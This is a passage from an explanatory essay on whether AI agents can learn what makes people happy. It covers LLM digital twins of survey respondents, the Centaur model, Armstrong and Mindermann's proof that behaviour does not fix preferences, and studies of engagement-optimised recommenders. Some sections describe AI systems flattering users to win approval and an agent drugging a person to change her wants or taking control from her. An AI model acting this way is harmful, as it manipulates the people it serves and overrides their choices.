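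Ahn and colleagues estimated the sizes of these parts from the answers of about 2,000 people who had answered the same questions twice, typically four weeks apart. Of the variation around the question averages, a accounted for 6.4 per cent, b for 54.8 per cent and e for 38.8 per cent. No forecaster can predict e, but it was less than half of the variation and does not fully account for the twins' errors. The twins recovered only about a tenth of b, the largest part, whereas people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58 per cent of it.

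An agent needs b to make Ana happy, rather than the average person with her age and job. Without it, the agent may give her a pay rise but leave her desk beside a noisy printer. The evidence suggests that asking her about noise would work much better than inferring her view from hundreds of answers about other things.

The twins' records may lack some of the necessary information, but the model also fails to use some of what they contain. When Ahn and colleagues gave the same records to a regression, it explained 15.4 per cent of the variation around the question averages, compared with 5.3 per cent for the twins. But the regression had also learned from other people's answers to the target question. As with life satisfaction, a simple method with data collected for the purpose did better than a general model without such data.

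Training the model further on human answers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. When Peng and colleagues did this to GPT-4.1, the spread of its answers to a typical question rose from 63 to 93 per cent of the human spread. But Ahn and colleagues found that it became worse at predicting how individuals differed on particular questions. Its average answers also went from 8.6 to 20.3 points away from the human averages on a 100-point scale.

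### When twins do better

Models do best on questions closely related to the information they already have about a person. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from a large German household survey and reached a correlation of 0.590. With that correlation, comparing two people's twins would correctly show which person gave the higher answer about 70 per cent of the time. They chose the test questions at random from the same survey that supplied the records, so a twin might have to predict one fact about someone's job from several others. Peng and colleagues gave their twins a harder test by designing new studies.

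Only about 4 per cent of the German test questions concerned attitudes, values and personality, while many more were about work, migration, income and housing. The result is encouraging for an agent that needs to fill gaps in a person's file, but it provides little evidence about whether the agent could predict that person's feelings. Kinzinger and Hartmann also report later figures for Park's interview-based simulations, which reached a relative accuracy of 83 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for simulations that used only demographic facts. The interviews therefore added some information about individuals, though most of the score did not depend on them.

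In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) Dutch people's survey answers from before 2023 and had them predict the same people's later answers. With no personal information, GPT-5.4 exactly matched 48 per cent of answers to the survey's regular questions. The best "twins", models given information about the person, matched 54 per cent. The twins were much better than the uninformed model at reproducing how a population's answers spread across the options, and changing the information they received mattered more than changing the model.

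The models came closest to the human distributions of answers on family and household, politics and values, and religion and ethnicity. They did worse on personality and on social life and leisure, where answers depend more on lived experience and how people see themselves. Felt happiness probably belongs with these harder subjects, because mood can change within hours, while a person's religion may stay the same for decades. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so they don't show how well current models can do. But the newer models that researchers did test were still weak at predicting individuals.

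### Predicting the effects of interventions

Averages and individual differences describe people as they are, but an agent also has to predict what will happen if it acts. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) examined 12 experiments in which each person received one of two versions of a question. They compared the version's average effect on people's answers with its average effect on the answers of digital twins built on GPT-4.1 mini. They also checked whether the twins could predict which people, among those who saw the same version, would give unusually high or low answers.

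Four of the experiments show how much these measures can differ. The framing experiment describes the same outcome as a gain or a loss. The anchoring experiment mentions an arbitrary number before asking for an estimate. The sunk-cost experiment tests whether money already spent affects a decision, and the proportion-dominance experiment tests whether people care more about the share of lives saved than the number.

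| Experiment | Effect on people | Effect on twins | Correlation among people who saw the same version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.003 |
| Anchoring | 0.93 | 0.12 | −0.008 |
| Sunk cost | −0.62 | 0.91 | 0.000 |
| Proportion dominance | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.260 |

The effects are in standard deviations. Twins reproduced the direction of the human effect in 7 of the 12 experiments, including framing. In four, the twins' effect had the opposite sign, although two of those effects were close to zero, and in the last the twins showed no effect. The median correlation was 0.028. Even when the twins correctly predicted that a change of wording would sway people, they could rarely predict whose answers would be unusual.

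The correlations do not directly measure who benefits most from a treatment, because nobody saw both versions. An agent would also need to know who benefits most to give each person the help that works for them. Wang and colleagues also tried newer models, including GPT-5.4, on questions about political opponents. Some measures improved, but the predictions did not reliably reduce the number of people researchers would have to survey.

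Zhang and Ma found similar gaps when they tested six models on 16 effects from research on biased judgement. Gemma 4 31B reproduced 5 of the effects and DeepSeek V4-Flash, the most successful, reproduced 11. The models often failed because their answers were more sensible or better informed than people's. In an anchoring experiment, people's estimates of the number of African countries drift towards a number they have just seen. Twins built on Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct answer, 54, in 99.95 per cent of cases. In a scenario about a vaccine with some risk of its own, about 45 per cent of people typically refuse it, but Zhang and Ma report refusal rates of 0.2 to 9.4 per cent for five of the models. An agent that planned a vaccination campaign around these twins would greatly overestimate how many people would turn up.

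Testing a model on well-known experiments can also make it look better than it is. People tend to stick with the default option, and Peng and colleagues found that their twins strongly reproduced this effect in a classic experiment but not in a new one. The training text probably includes descriptions of the classic result. This knowledge helps an agent repeat something psychologists have already studied, but a powerful agent would also consider actions that nobody has tried.

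Another obstacle is that text mostly describes people who differ in many ways at once. Zhang and Ma warn that telling a model that someone is 65 may also change what it assumes about her health, income and retirement. Changing her income in the description could likewise change the model's other assumptions about her. Suppose rich people average 7.5 for satisfaction and poor people 6.0, but two-thirds of the gap exists because the rich are healthier. Giving a poor woman money would then raise her satisfaction by 0.5 points. A model that predicts the usual answer of a rich person would forecast a gain of 1.5, three times the true gain. To get this right, the model has to keep her health fixed while changing her income, and the task of continuing text doesn't guarantee that it will.

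Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested how models extend research findings to unfamiliar cases. They had another model write fake research papers about invented influences on life satisfaction. In one version, listening to unicorn voices made people more satisfied and having a dinosaur companion made them less satisfied. The four models read the papers and predicted how satisfied people would be if they had these habits, or one of five habits in between, such as befriending creatures that speak riddles or keeping an ancient dragon as a pet.

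Predictions from GPT-4o mini, Gemma and Llama shifted gradually from one end of the range to the other, even though the papers never mentioned the habits in between. Reversing the fake findings reversed the shift, and papers about unrelated inventions did not produce it. Claude's predictions moved in the same direction, but too little to be statistically significant.

The researchers concluded that the models were relying on similar wording instead of understanding the concepts. They may be right, but a person who believed that dinosaurs make their owners miserable might reasonably worry about dragons too. Since there is no true answer about dragons, the experiment can't show whether the models generalised carelessly or sensibly. The risk of relying on wording is clearer with real interventions that sound alike, such as free therapy and compulsory therapy. An agent that had read only about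 the first could badly misjudge the second.

### Centaur

Training a language model on the results of psychology experiments can give it more psychological knowledge. Marcel Binz and colleagues did this in 2025 to create Centaur. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model, and rewrote 160 experiments as text transcripts. The experiments covered memory, learning and various kinds of decision, and included more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. Each transcript described the task and everything one participant had done in a session. The researchers trained the model to predict the participant's next choice, leaving its original parameters unchanged and training a small number of added ones.

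Centaur predicted the choices of people whose data was not used to train it, and also worked on some new tasks. It outperformed specialised models that psychologists had designed for individual experiments. Binz and colleagues presented it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition, which would explain memory, learning and decisions together. They also reported that its internal activity had become more similar to human brain activity.

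Critics of these models accept much of their predictive success but dispute what it shows. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that Centaur models behaviour without modelling cognition, because it proposes no mechanism by which people remember or decide. A theory of memory should rule out some results, such as people remembering long lists of words better than short ones. Orr and colleagues think Centaur could learn to predict such impossible data as readily as real data, so its fit to real data is weak evidence that it works like a mind.

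Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, add that many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, as with flight in birds and aeroplanes. They gave other language models a description of one task important to the claims about Centaur, and these models came close to Centaur's performance without special training on the task. They also found similar levels of agreement with brain scans in models that lacked Centaur's training, which weakens the case for treating this agreement as a sign that Centaur had acquired human ways of thinking.

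The critics are right that prediction alone does not identify the mechanism, though Centaur's success on new tasks is evidence that it learned something more general than a list of results. The mechanism may not matter to an agent that only needs to predict behaviour in situations like those in the training data, but it matters once the agent changes the conditions. A model that learned to predict which of two prizes people choose could fail if the agent altered their memory, their sleep or the reason they wanted the prizes. A correct theory of how people choose would be more likely to cover those cases.

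Training on experiments has not solved the problem of predicting individuals either. Peng and colleagues built digital twins on Centaur, and these twins did worse than the ones built on GPT. Kinzinger and Hartmann describe a follow-up by Binz and colleagues, which found that training a text predictor to be an assistant makes its behaviour less like that of people. Telling an assistant to play a particular person did not improve its predictions about individuals. A chatbot may therefore be a worse source of psychological predictions than the text predictor it was made from.

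Centaur's training data also consists of choices, but an agent that wants people to be happy needs to know how those choices feel to them. If Berridge is right that wanting and liking are separate, a model could predict every choice and still be wrong about whether people enjoyed what they chose.

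## Why perfect prediction of behaviour does not reveal what people want

Suppose a successor to Centaur predicted every human choice without error. An agent could use it to foresee what anyone would do, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that predictions alone cannot determine what people want.

Suppose Ana always chooses cake when a café offers her cake or salad. If she wants the cake, an agent can help by bringing it sooner. If she wants the salad but has poor self-control, the agent should hide the cake. If she eats cake purely from habit, the agent needs to do neither. An agent that copied her choices wouldn't need to know why she makes them, but it could never choose better than she does.

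### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with three mathematical objects. Her policy π gives the action she takes in each situation. Her reward function R gives every action in every situation a number from −1 to 1, which represents how much she wants it. Her planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy. It stands for everything between wanting and doing, including skill, bias, forgetfulness and false beliefs. A pair (p, R) fits the person if

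p(R) = π.

They assume that the observer already knows all of π and how the environment works. It can predict what Ana would do in every café, including those she will never visit, so it learns nothing by watching her for longer. Language models are still far from predicting individuals this well, but a worse predictor would have even less information.

At least three accounts of Ana fit her behaviour:

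| Account | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | How she chooses | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants cake and chooses well | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest reward | (p_g, R_π) |
| She wants salad and chooses as badly as possible | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lowest reward | (−p_g, −R_π) |
| She wants nothing and acts from habit | 0 | 0 | Takes cake whatever the rewards are | (p_π, 0) |

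Here p_g is a greedy planner, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and −p_g picks the one with the lowest. R_π gives a reward of 1 to whatever Ana does and 0 to everything else. The planner p_π returns π for every reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. Anyone who knows a person's policy can construct them mechanically, without learning anything more about her. The account in which Ana wants cake sounds sensible only because the example is small. If we apply it to her whole life, it implies that she never makes a mistake, so if she trips on the café steps, she must have wanted to trip.

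### Any wants fit any behaviour

Theorem 1 of the paper states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives satisfies this equation. For example, Ana might value salad at 0.9 and cake at 0.2 but have a planner that always takes cake.

Conversely, if a planner can produce π, some reward function makes it produce π. An observer who knows only the policy can therefore rule out some planners but no reward functions.

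The planner that always picks the worst option does respond to what Ana wants, since she would eat salad if she came to prefer cake. This sets it apart from a planner that ignores her wants, which may seem like a cheat. Mixed planners can also predict her behaviour, such as one that chooses well at work and badly at lunch.

Observing her in more situations would help if the observer could assume that she chooses well. If she paid £6 for cake when the salad was free, the observer could then conclude that she values the cake at least £6 more than the salad. But the purchase also fits the account in which she wants the salad, wants to keep her money, and chooses as badly as possible.

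An agent that served the wrong wants could do great harm. Let σ be the agent's own policy and V_R(σ) the total reward we expect it to collect according to R. Its regret is the difference between this and the best possible total:

Reg(σ, R) = max V_R − V_R(σ).

Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues. If every reward function is possible, then for any σ there is one that makes its regret at least half the largest regret any policy could have. To see why, take the R under which the gap between the best and worst policies is widest, and compare it with its opposite, −R. Whatever σ gains under R it loses under −R, so V_R(σ) cancels when we add the two regrets:

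Reg(σ, R) + Reg(σ, −R) = max V_R − min V_R.

The right-hand side is the largest possible regret, so at least one of the two regrets on the left must be half of it or more.

Suppose the agent orders Ana's lunch from two dishes, each of which could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to her. The worst mistake is to order a dish worth −1 when the other is worth 1, which gives a regret of 2. An agent that always orders cake could make this mistake. Tossing a coin lowers the worst-case expected regret to 1, and no policy can guarantee less. This bound covers only the worst case, so it doesn't imply that such a mistake is likely.

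### Why the simplest account may be wrong

Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest account that fits, usually resolves problems of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity K, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. One might hope that the simplest pair that fits Ana's behaviour would contain what she really wants.

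Let (p, R) be the simplest pair that fits. A program that outputs this pair needs only a short extra instruction, "apply p to R", to output her policy. Another short instruction turns the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. Therefore

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest pair) + c,

where c is the length of the extra instructions. If the simplest pair takes a million bits and the instructions take 100, the account in which Ana acts from habit takes at most 1,000,100 bits.

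Every pair (p, R) has a mirror image (−p, −R), in which the person wants the opposite and her planner reverses every reward. The two reversals cancel, so both pairs produce the same behaviour, and adding the reversals lengthens the description by only a few bits. An engineer could describe Ana equally briefly as maximising a reward or minimising a cost. An agent that mistook the cost for her reward and tried to maximise it would work against her.

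These results have been proved, but an account of near-minimal length can still be improbable. Observers who turn simplicity into probability usually halve an account's probability for each extra bit, so a pair 100 bits longer than Ana's real one would be 2¹⁰⁰ times less likely. If her real wants and planner formed the simplest pair, such an observer would find them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the real pair is not the simplest, but they present this as a conjecture.

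One argument is that the real pair must include exact information about Ana's biases. In one experiment, people who had just thought about the last digits of their social security number offered different prices for goods depending on those digits. The real pair would have to specify how large this effect is for Ana and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another argument is that people have searched for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

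The real pair could contain all this detail and still be the simplest, since Ana's behaviour is complicated too. But it has to specify both what she does and which of her actions are mistakes. The degenerate pairs need almost nothing for the second part, because they treat either none of her actions or all of them as mistakes. The real pair is therefore longer unless a short program can work out her mistakes from her behaviour. Nobody has found such a program, which is some evidence that none exists.

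A similar construction works in physics. Given a complete history of the universe, we could propose empty initial conditions and a single law, "this history happens". Most people still expect the true laws to be the shortest way of producing the history. Wants and a planner seem less likely to be the shortest way of producing human behaviour, because we have little reason to think that the brain stores its wants separately from the machinery that pursues them.

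The result also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the single character 0 stands for Ana's real wants and planner, which would make them the simplest pair. Switching languages changes an object's complexity by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only "reasonable" languages, in which the extra instructions are short, and they judge by intuition what counts as short. A language with built-in terms for temptation and regret might describe her real wants briefly, but its inventor would have had to decide what counts as temptation, and simplicity was supposed to replace that sort of judgement.

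### What people assume about one another

Armstrong grants in *practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* that it is usually obvious what other people want. He and Mindermann attribute this to shared normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Observations alone cannot justify these assumptions, but designers can build them into a machine.

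*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) examined one such assumption. It used an earlier experiment in which people saw 47 choices between groups of sweets and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. For instance, someone who takes one sweet when she could have had two others probably likes it a lot. People's rankings correlated at 0.98 with those of a model that assumes people choose almost rationally.

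When people choose for themselves, they are less rational than this. Across 9,831 choices between gambles, their decisions correlated at only 0.48 with the choices that would maximise expected value. Choosing between gambles is harder than choosing between sweets, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that people's shared assumption is partly false. An agent that adopted it might conclude that a man who plays a slot machine every night must enjoy it.

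Inferring what people want also requires knowing what else they could have done. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) gives the example of two people sharing one burrito, where what the sharing suggests about them depends on their other options. The paper uses language models to generate the alternatives an observer might have in mind. They could plausibly help with Ana too, by suggesting that cafés often have poor salads.

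The agent could also ask Ana what she wants. Her words are useful evidence, but the theorem treats speaking as another action, so the policy already includes everything she would say. If she says "I want cake", she may mean it, or she may want salad and be choosing as badly as possible, since saying this will get her cake. Almost nobody would take the second explanation seriously, because we assume that people usually tell the truth about what they want when they have no reason to lie. This assumption is very useful to an agent, but it doesn't cover every case. For example, if Ana says after lunch that she wishes she had ordered the salad, she may be admitting a weakness or just making a conventional remark.

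*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) takes another approach and trains a model to infer rewards from imperfect behaviour, using examples already labelled with the correct rewards. For people, someone would have to label the examples by judging what each person really wanted, so the assumptions would enter through those judgements.

### What a model can learn from human text

Language models' training data contains many remarks like "she wants to eat better, but she can't resist cake". How people describe one another is part of their behaviour, so an accurate predictor would predict that many people would say this about Ana. Armstrong's *other versions of no free lunch in value learning* claims that nobody could deduce human theory of mind, our ability to attribute mental states to others, just by observing humans. This is true if deducing it includes showing that the attributions are correct,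 but a machine can still learn which attributions people make. In the experiment with sweets, GPT-4o's rankings correlated at 0.97 with people's.

To this extent, the missing assumptions are part of general knowledge. A paperclip maximiser that negotiates with people has reason to predict what they will say about one another, so its world model may contain the same attributions, but only as facts about what people say. All three accounts of Ana are compatible with those facts, so an agent trying to help her also needs a goal or rule to treat ordinary attributions as a guide to what she wants.

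The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we treat people as having beliefs and desires because doing so helps us predict them. In *preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong describes a different purpose for attributing preferences, which is to satisfy them. Most agents without that purpose would have no use for a rule that infers preferences from behaviour, and a perfect predictor can already predict what people will do without one.

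Once a machine can predict what people would say, the rule "attribute wants as most people would" is one line and might take little work to add, whereas writing out all our assumptions about wants might take volumes. But the rule leaves choices open. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently. In another study, some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Ana's doctor might say that she wants to be healthy and is weak, while her friends say that she loves cake and is tired of people nagging her. The machine could predict both descriptions and still have to decide which to act on.

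Even small doubts about what a person wants matter if the agent can change that person. Suppose the agent is 99 per cent sure that it knows Ana's wants, and that her present life scores 0.5 by them. It could give her a drug that makes her love humming. She would then hum constantly but otherwise live almost as before, and her life would score 0.499 by her original wants. But the agent gives a 1 per cent chance that what counts is whatever she wants after taking the drug, in which case her life would score 1. The drug's expected score is 0.99 × 0.499 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.504, so the agent gives it to her. This problem resembles the error that Hibbard retracted. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the problem in general terms, and add that if Ana chooses badly, an agent that served her wants perfectly would have a further reason to take control away from her.

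### Looking inside the person

Evidence from a person's brain might show what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, who has been betting confidently but probably has a weaker hand. Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that she will probably lose. Her action is the same in both cases, but her reasoning differs and her rewards are exact opposites. But to read that reasoning in her brain, an observer would have to know which activity represents the cards and which represents winning.

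*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) attempts something similar with a language model, gpt-oss-20b, that moves around a simple grid. Over 3,194 decisions, the researchers asked whether its bad moves came from false beliefs, inappropriate preferences or a failure to act on the beliefs and preferences it had. To detect beliefs, they trained probes, small models that read another model's internal activity. They could check these probes because they knew the true state of the grid at every step. They had no record of the model's true preferences, so they inferred those by fitting a model of choice to its actions. People are even harder to study this way because nobody can record all of a person's brain activity.

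### What observers can recover if they assume a planner

Researchers usually get around the theorem by assuming a planner. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys work in economics and machine learning that infers preferences by assuming that people maximise expected reward, apart from random disturbances. This can work well. One project used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. The assumption is reasonable there because most people probably choose their routes fairly sensibly.

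Researchers often assume that people are Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they take each action with a probability proportional to exp(βR), where R is the action's reward and β measures how reliably they choose the better option. If Ana now takes cake only 73 per cent of the time and β is 1, cake must be worth about 1 more to her than salad, because e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) is about 0.73. The observer learns how strongly she prefers cake from how often she picks salad.

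*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers people who are still finding out what they like, such as a viewer trying different kinds of film. If the viewer's choices settle into the Boltzmann pattern, an observer can recover her rewards once their sum is fixed. If the observer knows only that her average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, it can learn which kind of film is best for her, but not how much better it is than the others. Likewise, the choices of someone who settles on cake may never show whether they found salad nearly as good or disgusting.

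Some ambiguity remains even if the observer knows the planner exactly. According to a theorem in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour determines rewards only up to a "potential", a number attached to each situation. For example, if we paid Ana a bonus for entering the café and charged her the same amount, adjusted for the delay, when she left, the payments would cancel out and she would behave as before. Researchers can get a unique answer by convention, such as setting the reward for one action to zero, but the convention isn't evidence about what she wants.

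If the observer assumes the wrong planner, it can become confident in the wrong answer. Suppose Ana wants salad but gives in to cake seven times out of ten. An observer who assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational will conclude that she wants cake, and more data will make it more confident. *Supervised Reward Inference* summarises a result by Skalse and Abate that incorrect models of behaviour almost always produce incorrect rewards. The wrong model may still fit the behaviour well. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability can be explained as the noisy pursuit of some reward.

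These results assume that we know how someone behaves. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that an observer who has seen an agent only in familiar situations may be unable to predict what it will do in new ones, even if the agent chooses optimally by its own beliefs and the observer knows its goal. In their example, a medical AI has learned exactly what two treatments do for its usual patients, and doctors are considering using it for people who also take a drug that controls their blood pressure. The AI could have either of two world models that make the same predictions for the usual patients. For the new patients, the second treatment scores 0.6 higher than the first in one model and 0.4 lower in the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. The doctors cannot tell from the AI's past behaviour which treatment it will choose for these patients.

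### From wants to happiness

The proof of Theorem 1 also works when R represents something other than wants. Let h(s, a) be how happy Ana feels when she does a in situation s, and replace the planner with a rule that turns feelings into behaviour. Then for any h and any behaviour, some rule produces that behaviour from h. An agent that tries to infer happiness from choices needs to know how people's wants lead to their choices, and also how they feel when they get what they want, since how much people want something may differ from how much they like it.

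Choices also reveal less about happiness because they depend on differences between options. If we raised Ana's reward for both cake and salad by the same amount, she would choose as before. Her choice therefore can't show whether she enjoys lunch or only finds it less miserable than the rest of her day. An agent can order her lunch without knowing this, but it would need to know to decide whether she or her neighbour needs more help.

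An agent that wants people to be happy can also use evidence other than their choices. Brain scans and drug experiments can distinguish between explanations that predict the same choice. These methods also require assumptions, such as Berridge's that a rat licking its lips likes the taste, but researchers can test such assumptions against one another.

What Ana wants may also depend partly on how we choose to describe her. If her brain doesn't store her wants separately, there may be no fact about whether she is weak-willed or just loves cake, and people could reasonably settle on either description. On most views, felt happiness doesn't depend on how we describe it. If everyone agreed to call a drugged patient happy when she felt nothing, everyone would be wrong.

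People have some evidence of how feelings relate to behaviour from their own experience, and they assume that others are broadly similar. A machine without feelings would have no such experience to draw on and would have to rely on what people say about their feelings.

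## Recommenders and chatbots trained on user approval

Companies train recommenders and chatbots without first developing a theory of what people want. They train recommenders, which choose the films, posts or videos each user sees, to increase plays, clicks or minutes spent, and they train chatbots to get more thumbs-up. These counts are proxies for how much people benefit, and they usually rise when people get something they like. Problems start when training pushes a count far beyond its ordinary range.

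### How a proxy collapses

Suppose a company gives each possible reply a score y = t + e, where t is how much the reply improves the user's well-being and e is an error. Let t and e be independent and follow bell curves with mean 0 and variances σ_t² and σ_e². The expected benefit of a reply that scores y is then

E[t | y] = y · σ_t² / (σ_t² + σ_e²).

If the target and the error have equal variances, a reply's expected target value is half its score, so a reply that scores 4 has an expected target value of 2. Choosing by score is worse than choosing by benefit, but it still helps, and it helps more when there are more replies to choose from. If both variances are 1, the expected target value is about 2.3 for the top-scoring reply out of 1,000 and about 3.4 for the top-scoring reply out of a million. Even if the error has nine times the variance of the target, a reply that scores 4 has an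 expected target value of 0.4.

This changes if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve. In the last column below, the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, a standard heavy-tailed example, with half of them between −1 and 1. The target still follows a bell curve with variance 1.

| Score | Expected target value with bell-curve errors | Expected target value with heavy-tailed errors |
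|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

When the errors in the scores are heavy-tailed, a very high score is much more likely to come from a large error than from a large benefit. An optimiser that keeps searching for higher scores therefore ends up with replies that are little better than average. The extra search is wasted, but it does no harm on average because the errors are unrelated to the benefits.

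Harm becomes likely when the system can directly widen the gap between a user's approval and their well-being. Suppose an honest reply adds 2 points to both, while a flattering reply adds 5 to approval and takes 1 from well-being. Over ten conversations, a system that maximises approval will flatter the user and gain 50 points of approval instead of 20, while the user loses 10 points of well-being instead of gaining 20. The company may be unable to predict this from its old records. If only one reply in a hundred used to be flattering, approval would have been a good guide to well-being until training made flattery common.

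A system might give a flattering reply because it aims at the user's well-being and mistakes approval for a sign of it, or because it aims at approval itself. Learning how flattery affects the user would fix only the first failure, because the second comes from rewarding approval instead of well-being.

### A platform that wants its users to be happy

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a platform whose goal is to make its users better off. It fails only because it lacks knowledge, since all it can observe is how much they watch.

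In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and they count the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants. Someone watches a series of videos. After each one, there is a probability q that she still wants more. There is also a probability p, which they call "moreishness", that the video draws her into the next one before she can decide whether to stop. A video is worth v to her on average while she still wants more, and nothing after that. Every video costs her W, the value of what she could have done instead. The expected totals are

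videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

In each line, the first term covers the videos she wanted and the second covers those she watched after she had had enough. If the net value would be negative, her reflective self doesn't open the app. With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, moreishness has these effects:

| Moreishness p | Videos watched | Net value to her |
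|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.909 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.92 | 0, because she quits | 0 |

A platform that maximised viewing would choose the fourth row. Viewing would rise steadily as the platform approached that point, and then one small further change would make her leave. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever a platform can change only moreishness, the setting with the most viewing gives the user a net value of zero.

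The platform can't solve this problem by monitoring her more closely during a session. She watches 10 videos whether p is 0 and q rises to 0.9, or q stays at 0.8 and p is 0.833, but she gains 20 in the first case and only 5 in the second. Eliminating moreishness could also leave her worse off, because gripping videos may be better ones. If v is 3 + p in the example, her net value peaks at about 11.5 when p is about 0.55.

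Kleinberg and colleagues show that the content people watch most can differ from the content that gives them the most value for only two reasons. It may be more moreish, or it may hold their interest for longer while giving them less value per item, as when a long series of instructional videos replaces a short one that would have been enough. If no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, maximising viewing is nearly the best thing a platform can do for its users.

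The platform therefore lacks specific knowledge, some of which it can get by asking users. If users say they wanted to watch 5 videos but watched 10, then p/(1 − p) is 5 and p is about 0.83. Platforms have far fewer survey answers than viewing records, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using the surveys to decide how much to trust the records. Minimising regretted viewing would be a poor goal in itself, because people who never open the app have no viewing to regret.

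The model is a theory of how platforms could fail and was not fitted to any platform's data. It also assumes that the reflective self is the real one. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot justify an assumption of this kind, though most people who have watched videos for longer than they meant to will find it reasonable.

### Engagement and what people say they want

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether people want what an engagement-based ranking shows them. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users of Twitter (now X), which ranked tweets using predictions of behaviour such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets in that ranking and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed.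 The users then read the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

On average, people wanted the tweets Twitter's ranking chose slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18. Experiments inside Twitter had already shown that the ranking makes people spend more time on the site. Engagement was therefore a proxy for stated preferences overall, though the gain was very small, and a misleading one for political tweets.

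The ranking's tweets also made readers angrier (by 0.27 standard deviations), sadder (0.09), more anxious (0.12) and happier (0.12). The researchers had predicted that readers would feel happier and less angry, sad and anxious. They reasoned that Twitter tested its rankings for whether users returned, and that users would return if the tweets made them feel good. An agent that checked only whether readers felt happier would have approved of this ranking.

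Milli and colleagues then ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by the user's stated preferences. The top ten contained less anger and left readers happier. They also contained less political hostility, but almost entirely because fewer tweets attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Stated preferences are also a proxy, and a platform that maximised them might give people a pleasant but one-sided view of politics. This part of the study was exploratory, and an engagement-based ranking had selected about half of the tweets in the pool. With millions of tweets to choose from, a platform might find civil ones from the other side that people were glad to read.

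### Guessing at long-term satisfaction

Streaming services know that people may watch for a whole evening without being glad they are members. According to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), Netflix's recommender optimises signals such as plays and thumbs ratings as proxies for whether members stay subscribed long term.

Li, Houthooft and colleagues (2026), in *GenRec*, describe how Netflix does this in a new recommender built on a language model. The model reads a text summary of what a member has watched and gives every title in the catalogue a score. It learns from past events, such as someone finishing a film or giving it a thumbs-up, and each event has a weight. In simplified form, training minimises

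Σ wᵢ · lossᵢ,

where lossᵢ is large if the model gave a low score to the title the member actually enjoyed. Separate reward models set the weights wᵢ, using historical data on which short-term events went with good long-term outcomes. Events gain weight if they tend to precede a member's return, wider exploration of the catalogue or continued engagement. A play with a weight of 2 therefore counts four times as much as a play with a weight of 0.5. Other weights serve business aims, such as giving games and live events enough exposure.

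In a four-week test on about 10 per cent of Netflix's traffic, the new recommender improved the company's core online metric by 0.006 per cent, which was statistically significant because Netflix has hundreds of millions of members. Li and colleagues say the goal is long-term member utility, which they call a proxy for satisfaction and retention. But the system never observes satisfaction. It uses plays to predict whether members will return, and the link between returning and being satisfied is assumed. Past correlations between plays and returns may also be misleading. If devoted members are the ones who find obscure documentaries, the documentaries will appear to have made them devoted.

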